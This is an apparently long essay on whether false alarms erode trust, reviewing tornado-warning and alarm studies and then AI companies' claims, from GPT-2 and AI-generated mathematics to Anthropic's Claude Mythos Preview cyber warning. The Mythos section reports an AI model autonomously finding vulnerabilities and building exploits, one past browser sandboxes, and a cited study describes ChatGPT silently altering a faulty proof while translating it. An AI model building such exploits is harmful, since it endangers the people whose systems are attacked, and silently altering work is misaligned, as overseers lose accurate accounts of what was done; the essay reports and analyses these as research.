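When Roulston and Smith calculated how often a forecaster should warn an intolerant audience, they had to assume how quickly people stop responding to unreliable warnings. Other researchers have tried to measure this, mostly by studying weather warnings or machine alarms, which are frequent and can be checked against what happened. In controlled experiments they have usually found a cry-wolf effect, but studies of real tornado warnings have had conflicting results. None of these studies tests warnings about AI.

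### Tornado warnings in the United States

The US National Weather Service issues each tornado warning for a particular area and period. It counts the warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down there in that time, which happens with about three in four warnings. Official advice is to shelter as soon as a warning arrives, so people who have learnt to wait and see take a serious risk.

Most earlier research on hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no cry-wolf effect, according to a review in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) was one exception, and it counted deaths and injuries instead of asking people how they would respond. Simmons and Sutter compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios, using a statistical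 model to hold other factors constant. When an area's ratio was one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, the model predicted 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. The effect held when they calculated the ratio over different areas and periods.

Simmons and Sutter also estimated that false alarms and the length of advance warning had about equally large effects on casualties. They concluded that the weather service probably couldn't save lives just by trading misses for false alarms, or the reverse, and would need better forecasts.

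Their data don't show whether the people who died had heard a warning and ignored it. Trainor and colleagues came closer by asking people what they had done. Between 2008 and 2010, they completed 804 telephone interviews with households in 17 US counties, within a few weeks of a tornado or a tornado warning. Their results imply that when a county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a household took any protective action were about 18% lower. If half the households in one county acted, about 45% would act in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher. For the same ten-point difference, the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower. Households without a family emergency plan also had lower odds of acting, by as much as if their county's ratio were nearly 40 points higher.

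The same people had little idea how often the warnings were false. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the official ratio in most areas was above 50%. Once Trainor and colleagues allowed for other factors, the official ratio didn't predict people's ratings, but people who trusted their local forecasters more thought false alarms were rarer. The ratings didn't predict who would take protective action either.

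Trainor and colleagues describe this as the first direct quantitative evidence linking false-alarm ratios to protective behaviour, and urge "significant caution" in interpreting it. Only 11% of the households they tried to reach took part, and 31% of those interviewed were over 65. The ratio was the same for everyone in a county, so the 804 interviews covered at most 17 different ratios. Any other difference between those counties could explain part of the result.

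A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. It used four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States, conducted in the summer of 2016. The false-alarm ratio in respondents' counties averaged 87% to 88%, but people estimated it at 39%, and their estimates were almost uncorrelated with the official figures (about 0.01). Neither the official ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they had acted on an alert. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted.

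Lim and colleagues also asked how people would react to a false alarm. About 58% agreed that they would be more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, and 38% agreed that they would second-guess it. Respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, but their anger did not differ significantly.

### Why the tornado studies disagree

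The gap between the two surveys is unlikely to be due to chance. Lim and colleagues' published figures imply that when the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher, the odds of acting were 3% to 6% higher. Allowing for sampling error, their data could be consistent with a fall of about 6% in those odds, but hardly with the 18% fall that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

The range of ratios may matter more. About 30% of the respondents in the southeastern surveys lived in counties where every tornado warning over five years had been a false alarm, and most of the rest lived with very high ratios too. If people stop paying attention once most warnings are false, comparing a ratio of 80% with one of 100% won't reveal it. The ratios were also imprecise, because counties averaged only about 13 warnings in the five years. One more tornado could lower a county's ratio by eight points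 without residents noticing any change in the warnings. Trainor and colleagues also asked about an event within the past few weeks, which people probably remembered better than the past tornadoes in Lim and colleagues' survey.

Casualty records don't depend on memory and, unlike surveys, they include people who died. But a high death toll can have causes other than people ignoring warnings. The Southeast has many brief, weak tornadoes, which make false alarms a particular worry there, and many mobile homes, which are dangerous in a tornado. An area like that could have both more false alarms and more deaths even if everyone responded to every warning. *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) makes this criticism of observational studies in general. Where people live is related to how accurate their forecasts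 are, but also to their income, their background risk and their willingness to take risks, and these influences are hard to separate.

The difference between actual and perceived ratios is easier to explain. The weather service doesn't tell the public when a warning turns out to be false. People may become slower to respond after several uneventful warnings without ever counting them, so a survey question about the frequency of false alarms may mostly measure how much they like their forecasters. People who perceived more false alarms may have taken more action because responding to a warning makes a false alarm more noticeable. A family that spent an hour in the cellar for nothing is more likely to remember it than a family that slept through the warning. If so, the correlation doesn't show that noticing false alarms makes people respond more.

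The casualty figures and the telephone survey make it hard to rule out a cry-wolf effect for tornadoes, but neither can establish how large it is. That would require researchers to decide who receives false alarms, which they can't ethically do with real tornadoes.

### Experiments with artificial warnings

In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked participants to decide whether to salt a town's roads. In each trial, participants saw a forecast of the overnight low temperature and a computer's advice on whether to salt. They paid a large penalty if they left the roads unsalted and the temperature fell below freezing. Different groups received advice with different rates of false alarms.

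The experiment had 354 participants, according to a Newswise press release, *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. In one group, 29 of the 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%). In another, 38 of 56 were (68%), and people in this group trusted the advice less, followed it less often and made decisions that cost them more. The ratio was only four points higher, but the number of false alarms was nearly a third higher, so people may react more to how often they have salted for nothing than to the ratio. The effect was moderate, and LeClerc and Joslyn call false alarms a possible "subtle contributing factor" when people disregard warnings.

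Lowering the false-alarm rate slightly made no significant difference to compliance or the quality of decisions, and a very low rate made decisions worse. A system that seldom raises false alarms will usually miss more of the nights when it does freeze, and Hembach-Stunden and colleagues suggest that these misses may have reduced people's trust in the advice. If so, someone who holds back warnings to protect their credibility could still lose it by missing real dangers. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than cutting false alarms did.

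Hembach-Stunden and colleagues ran their own online experiment with members of the British public, who played through ten imaginary seasons. At the start of each season, participants received 500 points and a forecast giving the probability of extreme weather, with a warning if the probability was 60% or more. They said how much they would pay for full protection. The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive forecasts that were accurate, warned too often or warned too rarely. By design, about 28% of the warnings in the accurate version would be false alarms, compared with about 57% in the version that warned too often.

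People who had received the excessive warnings offered less for protection when a new warning came, but this effect was small compared with that of the stated probability. Even people who had received many false alarms paid more when the forecast gave a higher chance of extreme weather. People whose forecasts had missed extreme seasons paid more for protection, both with and without a warning. LeClerc and Joslyn's results suggested the opposite, that misses reduce compliance, so it remains unclear whether misses make people distrust a warning system or just become more careful.

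The clearest comparison between probabilities and plain advice comes from the economists Gary Bolton and Elena Katok, in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* Their players faced a possible loss of 100 tokens in each of 100 rounds. In one version, they could pay 75 tokens to avoid the risk, so by the cost-loss rule protection was worth buying only when the chance of loss was above 75%. They knew that the chance averaged 50%, so the best default was to take the risk and depart from this only when a forecast gave good reason. Each group had 30 students. The table shows how often they made the better choice:

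| What players saw each round | Took the risk when that was better | Paid for protection when that was better |
|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 77% | 22% |
| The probability of loss | 81% | 88% |
| Advice to pay or to take the risk | 86% | 62% |
| Both | 83% | 82% |

Plain advice worked slightly better than probabilities at keeping people on the default, but much worse at getting them to buy protection. Bolton and Katok attribute this partly to the cry-wolf effect. After each wrong forecast, players were less likely to depart from the default when the next forecast called for it. Their estimates imply that each wrong forecast cut the odds of departing by roughly 5% if players saw probabilities, and by roughly 9% if they saw only advice. The difference makes sense because advice to "pay for protection" seems wrong when no loss follows, whereas a forecast of an 80% chance of loss already includes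 that possibility. But players also became more likely to choose correctly with practice.

When a forecaster loses credibility, people seem to go back to whatever they would have done without a forecast, which isn't always the riskier choice. In another version of the game, protection cost only 25 tokens, so the best default was to buy it, and the forecast was meant to identify the rounds when players could safely go without. Players followed these forecasts 94% of the time when they saw probabilities and 68% when they saw only advice. Wrong forecasts again made them less willing to leave the default, which in this version was the cautious choice.

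Bolton and Katok then tested whether explaining the advice would work as well as giving the probability. They told some players exactly how the advice weighed the cost of protection against the expected loss, but this was a poor substitute. The players already knew that the advice would earn them the most money on average, but without the probability they couldn't tell a close call from a near-certainty.

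### When people can check an alarm

In the experiments so far, people couldn't investigate a warning before deciding whether to believe it. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, examined what happens when they can. In four laboratory experiments with 256 participants in total, people used an alarm system to help with a quality-control task while also working on other tasks. Depending on the group, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true.

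In one experiment, 56 students responded to alarms they had no way to check. When half or fewer of the alarms were true, most students left a significant number unanswered. Earlier research had found that people sometimes ignore every alarm from a system they consider unreliable, but more often respond to roughly the share they think are true. This habit, called *probability matching*, is usually a poor compromise. If 30% of alarms are true and an operator responds to a random 30% of them, she will miss 70% of the real problems and still waste effort on false ones. She would do better to answer every alarm if a miss is serious enough, or none if it isn't.

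In a further experiment, participants could check an alarm against the underlying data, though this took time away from another task. The cry-wolf effect then fell "dramatically". It still fell when Manzey and colleagues made checking more laborious, but the results changed when they gave people an additional simultaneous task. Being able to check an alarm seems to help most when people aren't already overloaded, but people in real control rooms often are.

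In *Check or reject?* (2025), von der Linde, Göcke and colleagues asked people to use a fire-warning app on their phones for two weeks. In a study with 265 app users, false alarms significantly reduced trust in the app, motivation and intention to use it. In a smaller study with 58 users, the researchers also observed people on site after false alarms and interviewed them. Fire-safety training beforehand increased motivation, while adding game-like features to the app made no difference. These studies are more realistic than a game with tokens, but people used the app for only two weeks, and a lower intention to use it doesn't show that they would ignore a warning of a real fire.

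### What carries over to AI warnings

Each player in Bolton and Katok's game saw 100 forecasts and 100 outcomes in about 45 minutes. Someone who follows AI closely may hear a few serious warnings in a year, about different models and dangers, from people with different records. That is too few to learn a false-alarm ratio from experience, so their reactions probably depend more on a few memorable cases and on what they already think of the speaker. Someone who says the public has stopped listening because "AI people have cried wolf too often" assumes that people have learned from false alarms, but these experiments show such learning only when the conditions for it are much better.

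The outcomes of AI warnings are also harder to establish. A tornado either touches down in the warned area or it doesn't. But if a company warns that criminals could use its model for cyberattacks and no large attack follows, the company can say that its safeguards worked, a critic can say that there was never any danger, and someone else can say that it is too early to tell. Listeners therefore have to decide for themselves what counts as a false alarm. Trust affected people's impressions even of tornado warnings, where false alarms are officially counted. Two people who disagree about whether AI companies are honest could look at the same record and form very different impressions of how often the companies have been wrong.

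Nobody in the experiments gained from being believed, and the National Weather Service doesn't profit from its warnings. Even so, when Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 35% described a warning given without good reason, and a few said that forecasters had lied. About 41% described a reasonable warning that didn't come true. People have more reason to suspect an unjustified or dishonest warning when it comes from an AI company that is raising money, so the company might lose more trust than a forecaster would if the warning failed. But many listeners already discount what AI companies say, so they have less trust to lose. None of the experiments varied the forecaster's motives, so they can't be used to estimate either effect.

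Most people who hear that an AI model may be dangerous can't do anything comparable to sheltering from a tornado, so any cry-wolf effect among the public would have to show up in what people pay attention to, whom they trust and what they ask of politicians. The fire-warning app studies measured trust and intentions, so they are probably a better guide here than tornado deaths. The comparison with machine alarms is much closer for some professionals, such as a hospital's computer security staff. They receive frequent, specific warnings about software flaws, can often check them, and can install an update or disconnect a system. If AI tools begin to send them many more reports and most turn out to be false, the experiments by Manzey and colleagues give good reason to expect staff to leave some true ones unanswered, especially when they are short of time.

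People who hear AI forecasts may also have a default action, like the players in Bolton and Katok's game, but the default differs between listeners. A software buyer who stops believing AI companies will probably carry on as before, while a safety organisation that already plans for AGI within a few years may keep to that plan and disregard reassuring news. If they behave like the players in the game, a run of bad forecasts would make each more attached to its starting position.

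AI models also differ from tornadoes in that they become more capable every few months. A resident's experience of past tornado warnings is a fair guide to the next one, but if the danger from AI grows with capability, as in Alexander's drug example, past false alarms are weaker evidence about a new model. People may still apply the habits they learnt from weather forecasts and fire drills, where those habits worked reasonably well.

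Stating a probability helped in both the road-salting experiment and Bolton and Katok's game, so it is one of the more promising ideas to borrow for AI warnings. But the probabilities in the game were correct, because Bolton and Katok had set the odds. An estimate that a model has a 5% chance of helping someone build a weapon is a matter of judgement, and a company that wants attention can exaggerate a number as easily as a description. Letting people check warnings also looks promising, but participants in the alarm experiments could inspect the data themselves. Most people can't test a new AI model for dangerous abilities, so they need someone else to check the warning and must decide whether to trust the checker.

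## What did listeners conclude when AI companies' claims fell short?

Few people can test an AI company's claims themselves, but many hear when a claim fails in public. OpenAI has provided several well-known examples since 2019. Each time, listeners drew conclusions about how fast AI was improving and whom to believe in future, and enough has happened since to check many of those conclusions.

### GPT-2 and "too dangerous to release"

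In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributed this decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", such as writing misleading news articles, impersonating others, or mass-producing spam and abusive posts.

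OpenAI called its decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2 an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It did not predict a disaster. It knew that some other researchers would be able to reproduce the model, but holding back the full version would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss the implications. OpenAI was also fairly frank about the model's weaknesses, reporting that GPT-2 sometimes wrote about fires burning under water and that only about half of its samples were reasonable even on popular topics.

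Opinion was divided over whether OpenAI should release the full GPT-2 model. The next day, the research and teaching group fast.ai published *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which made a case for release but did not claim to settle the question. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to generate and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

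OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the available versions and knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Some researchers thought these copies had made the withholding pointless, MIT Technology Review reported, but Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which has OpenAI as a member, called the staged release "a useful experiment". When OpenAI released the full model, it said that larger language models had come out since August and that it was completing the staged release so that the field would have a test case.

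Critics of later AI warnings tend to leave out the hedges in earlier ones. In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson writes that OpenAI said it was withholding GPT-2 "because it was too dangerous". She adds that when the company released it, nothing happened except that people became more intrigued by what OpenAI was building. OpenAI's original announcement never called the model too dangerous to release. Olson uses the episode as a precedent in discussing Anthropic's 2026 warning about Claude Mythos Preview, although she also calls Anthropic's evidence unsettling.

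OpenAI reported little or no misuse of GPT-2, but only for the first six months and the smaller versions, and spammers don't usually say which software they use. Withholding the full model probably did little to prevent misuse, because five other groups already had it. The warning was therefore a false alarm, if a mild one, but it is weak evidence about how well OpenAI judges danger. Suppose a listener thinks OpenAI is equally likely to judge danger well or to exaggerate it, and that serious misuse would follow 20% of warnings from good judges and 2% of warnings from exaggerators. When no serious misuse follows, her belief that OpenAI judges danger well falls only from 50% to 45%.

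Critics have one good reason to connect the two warnings. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement, so listeners may reasonably count it as part of their record. But a single hedged warning about fake text has little bearing on whether a model seven years later can break into computers.

### The GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 after heavy promotion, in which Altman compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Many users thought it only modestly better than what they already had. Some were annoyed because OpenAI had removed older models they liked.

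Some listeners took the disappointment as a sign that progress was stalling. Newport asked in The New Yorker whether AI might not get much better than this. David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, argued that the "doomers" had been wrong. He wrote that they had expected one model to start improving itself and leave the others behind, but that the leading models were converging on similar performance.

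Measurements suggested that GPT-5 continued progress at about its earlier pace. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Its estimate was a little over two hours for GPT-5, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. At that rate the figure would double in about six months, close to the seven months or so that METR had found for the years since 2019. GPT-5 was also on trend in the Capabilities Index, a single score that the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests.

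GPT-5 was roughly what someone who had followed the trend should have expected, not a jump in capability. Users were comparing it with its promotion or with models only a few months old. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5, the same model might have looked like a breakthrough.

Sacks was right that the leading models were close together, which counted against forecasts that one company would suddenly pull away. But competitors can stay close while all of them speed up, so the narrow gap wasn't evidence that AI had levelled off. Just over a year later, academic mathematicians told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that AI had suddenly entered their field in the previous six months, and that for the first time language models seemed able to produce results that could lead to new discoveries.

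The launch is some of the best evidence that overclaiming can make people underestimate progress, because an ordinary gain seemed like a failure compared with what Altman had promised. It is less clear whether the launch changed anyone's mind. Sacks was already hostile to the "doomers", so the disappointment may only have given him a better argument for what he believed, much as players in Bolton and Katok's game fell back on their default after a bad forecast.

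### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published, and OpenAI's staff withdrew the claim.

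Searching old papers for forgotten solutions is useful work, and an accurate announcement might have impressed mathematicians. Instead, the episode became a standard example of AI hype. Listeners could reasonably conclude that they should wait for a mathematician to check such claims, and that lesson has held up well. Within a year, though, language models had produced new mathematics, so any listener who had concluded that they could only look it up was wrong.

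In September 2026, Epoch gave a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, 68 Erdős problems that were still open. It solved 2 of them (3%) under a fixed budget, and reportedly 5 (7%) across all attempts. It failed on more than nine in ten, but two real solutions were still a clear advance on GPT-5, which had solved none of the ten problems that OpenAI's staff credited it with. The gap between 2 and 5 also matters to anyone reading company announcements, because companies may report the best result from many attempts without mentioning what the failed ones cost.

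### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI told reporters that an unreleased model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Engineers and weather forecasters use the Navier–Stokes equations to describe how fluids move. Nobody knew whether a smooth flow could "blow up" under these equations, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

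OpenAI claimed to have solved Navier-Stokes less than a year after its Erdős embarrassment. Stan (2026) raised the obvious objection in the headline *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*. The same day, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the result as real. OpenAI soon published a 166-page proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. Readers who had suspended judgement could then start checking the proof, but dismissing the claim because of the Erdős affair would have been a mistake.

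In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI claims to prove that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. The official problem has four statements, A to D, and OpenAI claims to have established C and D. The Next Web judged in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* that the published material narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

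About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem at once and solved it 88 hours after the first ones started. Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. NPR estimated the computing cost at $6–10 million. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, told NPR that the Lean code ran as expected and that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. He also said the paper "doesn't teach us much" as written.

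A Lean check proves less than many people assume. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show why in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. The theorem is true, but the proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT silently used the correct factorisation, and the resulting Lean code was sound and passed the check, although the written proof was still wrong.

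Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives. The closest Lean result takes a different route and is weaker because it needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) calls the problem "unlikely to be fatal" and reports OpenAI's reply that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

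There is good evidence that OpenAI's theorem is true, and weaker evidence that its paper correctly explains why. The Clay Institute has been cautious throughout. On 11 September, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) described the problem as "apparently" settled. Nearly three months later, Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" and gave no verdict. UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, adds that humans have not yet verified OpenAI's solution as confidently as a more recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers.

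Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that proof on 20 November 2026 after working on it with Claude. The next day, two organisations that support Lean and its mathematics library certified it, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was the same as the library's own statement of the hypothesis. This step matters because Lean checks only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, not that the statement is the real problem, as Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) explains.

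Other recent claims have had less outside checking. On the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also claimed that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had yet checked this. In October, OpenAI said that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem, concerning the Yang–Mills theory that physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists declared themselves satisfied on 10 November. But OpenAI had convened this committee, its members didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, and OpenAI had not shared that proof with anyone else. The Lean code that others would need to repeat the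 check is public.

Even if the Navier–Stokes theorem is true, it is unclear how much the model did unaided. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumours turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster, who were working on a related question. Buckmaster believes that OpenAI knew more about their approach than it admitted. OpenAI denies seeing any of the pair's work before they released it, but says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. If Buckmaster is right, the theorem is weaker evidence of a capability jump.

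### The 722 manuscripts

In September 2026, OpenAI also said that its unreleased model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, without saying which. Outsiders could not check this claim until 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. An independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings.

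OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had ruined the argument in one and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up 2.4% of the collection, but this isn't an estimate of the error rate, because few people can have read more than a fraction of the manuscripts by then.

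About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of 700 AI mathematical works come with Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious. He worries most about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked, and he wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the writing AI slop and said he would probably have deleted it if a stranger had emailed it to him. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era for mathematics.

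Lean would not have caught the Erdős mistake. The solutions that GPT-5 found in 2025 may well have been correct, but the claim that they were new was false, and only people who know the literature can check that. Hundreds of the new manuscripts still need the same check, even those with flawless Lean proofs. Still, if Sutherland is roughly right, the collection contains many genuine results, and three quick withdrawals are a poor reason to ignore the rest. Dismissing all 722 because of the sign error would mean judging the whole collection by a small measured failure.

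### Who cried wolf?

In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world kept not ending. People who make this complaint often combine several kinds of statement from different speakers, and not all of them have failed:

| Statement | Kind | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
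| GPT-5 has solved ten open Erdős problems (OpenAI staff, 2025) | Company boast | False, and OpenAI's staff withdrew it |
| People could misuse GPT-2 to mass-produce fake text (OpenAI, 2019) | Danger warning without a date or probability | OpenAI had found no misuse six months later |
| AI companies should pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 (Future of Life Institute, 2023) | Precautionary proposal | Companies carried on, and no catastrophe followed |
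| AI smarter than people will arrive in 5 to 20 years (the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, 2023) | Forecast | Can't fail until 2043 |
| GPT-5 shows that AI progress is stalling (various commentators, 2025) | Sceptical prediction | Wrong within about a year |

The claim about the Erdős problems was false, and it came from employees of OpenAI, which sells the model. It should lower a listener's trust in OpenAI's next milestone announcement, but it has no bearing on Hinton's forecast or on a warning from an academic who has never worked at the company.

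In response to Roose's complaint, many safety advocates say that hardly anyone on their side has made a specific prediction of catastrophe that then failed. Some evidence supports them. Neither the 2023 pause letter nor the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many AI researchers signed the same year said when a disaster would happen. When someone who shares these worries asked on Twitter for failed predictions, no reply contained one that was both specific and already disproved. But fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, and the writer's followers mostly held the same views. An audit by someone with no stake in the answer would be more convincing, but nobody seems to have done one.

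Advocates are probably right that few predictions of catastrophe have failed, but this doesn't show that their judgement is good, because a warning without a date can't fail. Barnett and colleagues make a similar complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares. Failed forecasts of when AGI will arrive are much easier to find. Critics sometimes count these as failed predictions of doom, although a late arrival isn't evidence about whether AGI would be dangerous.

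Precautionary proposals are harder to classify. Under the cost-loss rule, someone can sensibly propose a pause while believing that disaster is unlikely, so the absence of a disaster doesn't prove them wrong, but the proposal can still be badly judged. In 2023 the Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, recommended outside audits and a readiness to halt or withdraw models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Companies had already released models above the lower figure, including one that Meta had made free to download, and these had done no catastrophic harm. The Future Society had asked for expensive protection against a danger that was evidently small at that level, though it had not predicted that those models would cause a catastrophe.

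The public rarely notices these distinctions, because a proposal to restrict a technology sounds like a claim that the technology is about to do harm. A proposal is harder to mistake for a prediction of harm if it states that the probability of harm is low.

Some speakers belong in more than one row of the table. Altman promoted GPT-5 and has also warned of catastrophe, so his boasts can fairly make listeners doubt his warnings, at least where both depend on his word about what OpenAI's models can do. His boasts give them less reason to doubt the people who signed the pause letter, many of whom were objecting to what companies like his were doing.

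## Was the Claude Mythos warning hype?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Outsiders have since tested this warning in unusual detail. Within about two months, a government institute, several security firms and the maintainers of some widely used programs had run the model or worked through its findings. They mostly found a real jump in AI's computer security abilities. But a rival company was closer behind than much of the press coverage suggested, and nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check some of its claims.

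### What Anthropic claimed

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is a working attack that uses one. Anthropic made its claims about both in the announcement, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and in a technical post on the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The main ones were:

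- Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.
- AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.
- The model was a leap beyond Anthropic's previous best, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus had built two working exploits in several hundred attempts on flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mythos Preview built 181.
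- It did nearly all of this without human help, and non-experts could use it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked for an exploit in the evening and found a working one the next morning.
- Other developers would soon have similar models, and the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.
- Giving the model to defenders first would let them start securing the most important systems before that happened.

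Anthropic set up Project Glasswing for this last purpose, giving the model to companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Cisco, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learnt.

Outsiders couldn't check much of this in April. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues conceded that this made some of their claims difficult to verify. As a partial remedy, they published hashes, short digital fingerprints of documents describing certain flaws and exploits. Nobody can work out a document from its hash, but if Anthropic later swapped in a different document, the hash wouldn't match. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days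 of reporting the flaw. A hash proves only that a file existed, and Carlini and colleagues pointed out that the files could be empty. Even so, the promise made these claims more credible, because Anthropic would embarrass itself if it had nothing to publish.

The announcement was also more confident than the technical post. Anthropic stated as a fact that the model had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, while Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain of the severity. Human experts had reviewed only 198 of the reports by then. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. The figure of thousands was an extrapolation from those 198 reports, so Anthropic overstated what it knew at the time, whatever later reviews found.

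### The first week of doubt

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised AI hype, replied the next day with *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had switched off important protections in its demonstration, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work in a simplified setting, and that the model was only slightly better than other recent models. He still thought it showed a need to get regulation and technical defences in order.

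Marcus was right about the protections. The 181 Firefox exploits worked against a test version of the browser without its *sandbox*, a barrier that stops a hijacked part of a program from reaching the rest of the computer. Carlini and colleagues disclosed this in a footnote. The figure doesn't show that Mythos Preview could take over the computer of someone using ordinary Firefox. It does show a large difference between the two models, since Opus 4.6 nearly always failed against the same easier target. Carlini and colleagues also described a separate browser exploit that got past the sandboxes, but published only its hash.

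Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* appeared a week after the announcement. He was responding partly to Thomas Friedman of The New York Times, who had written that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system. Anthropic's own claims were alarming but did not go that far.

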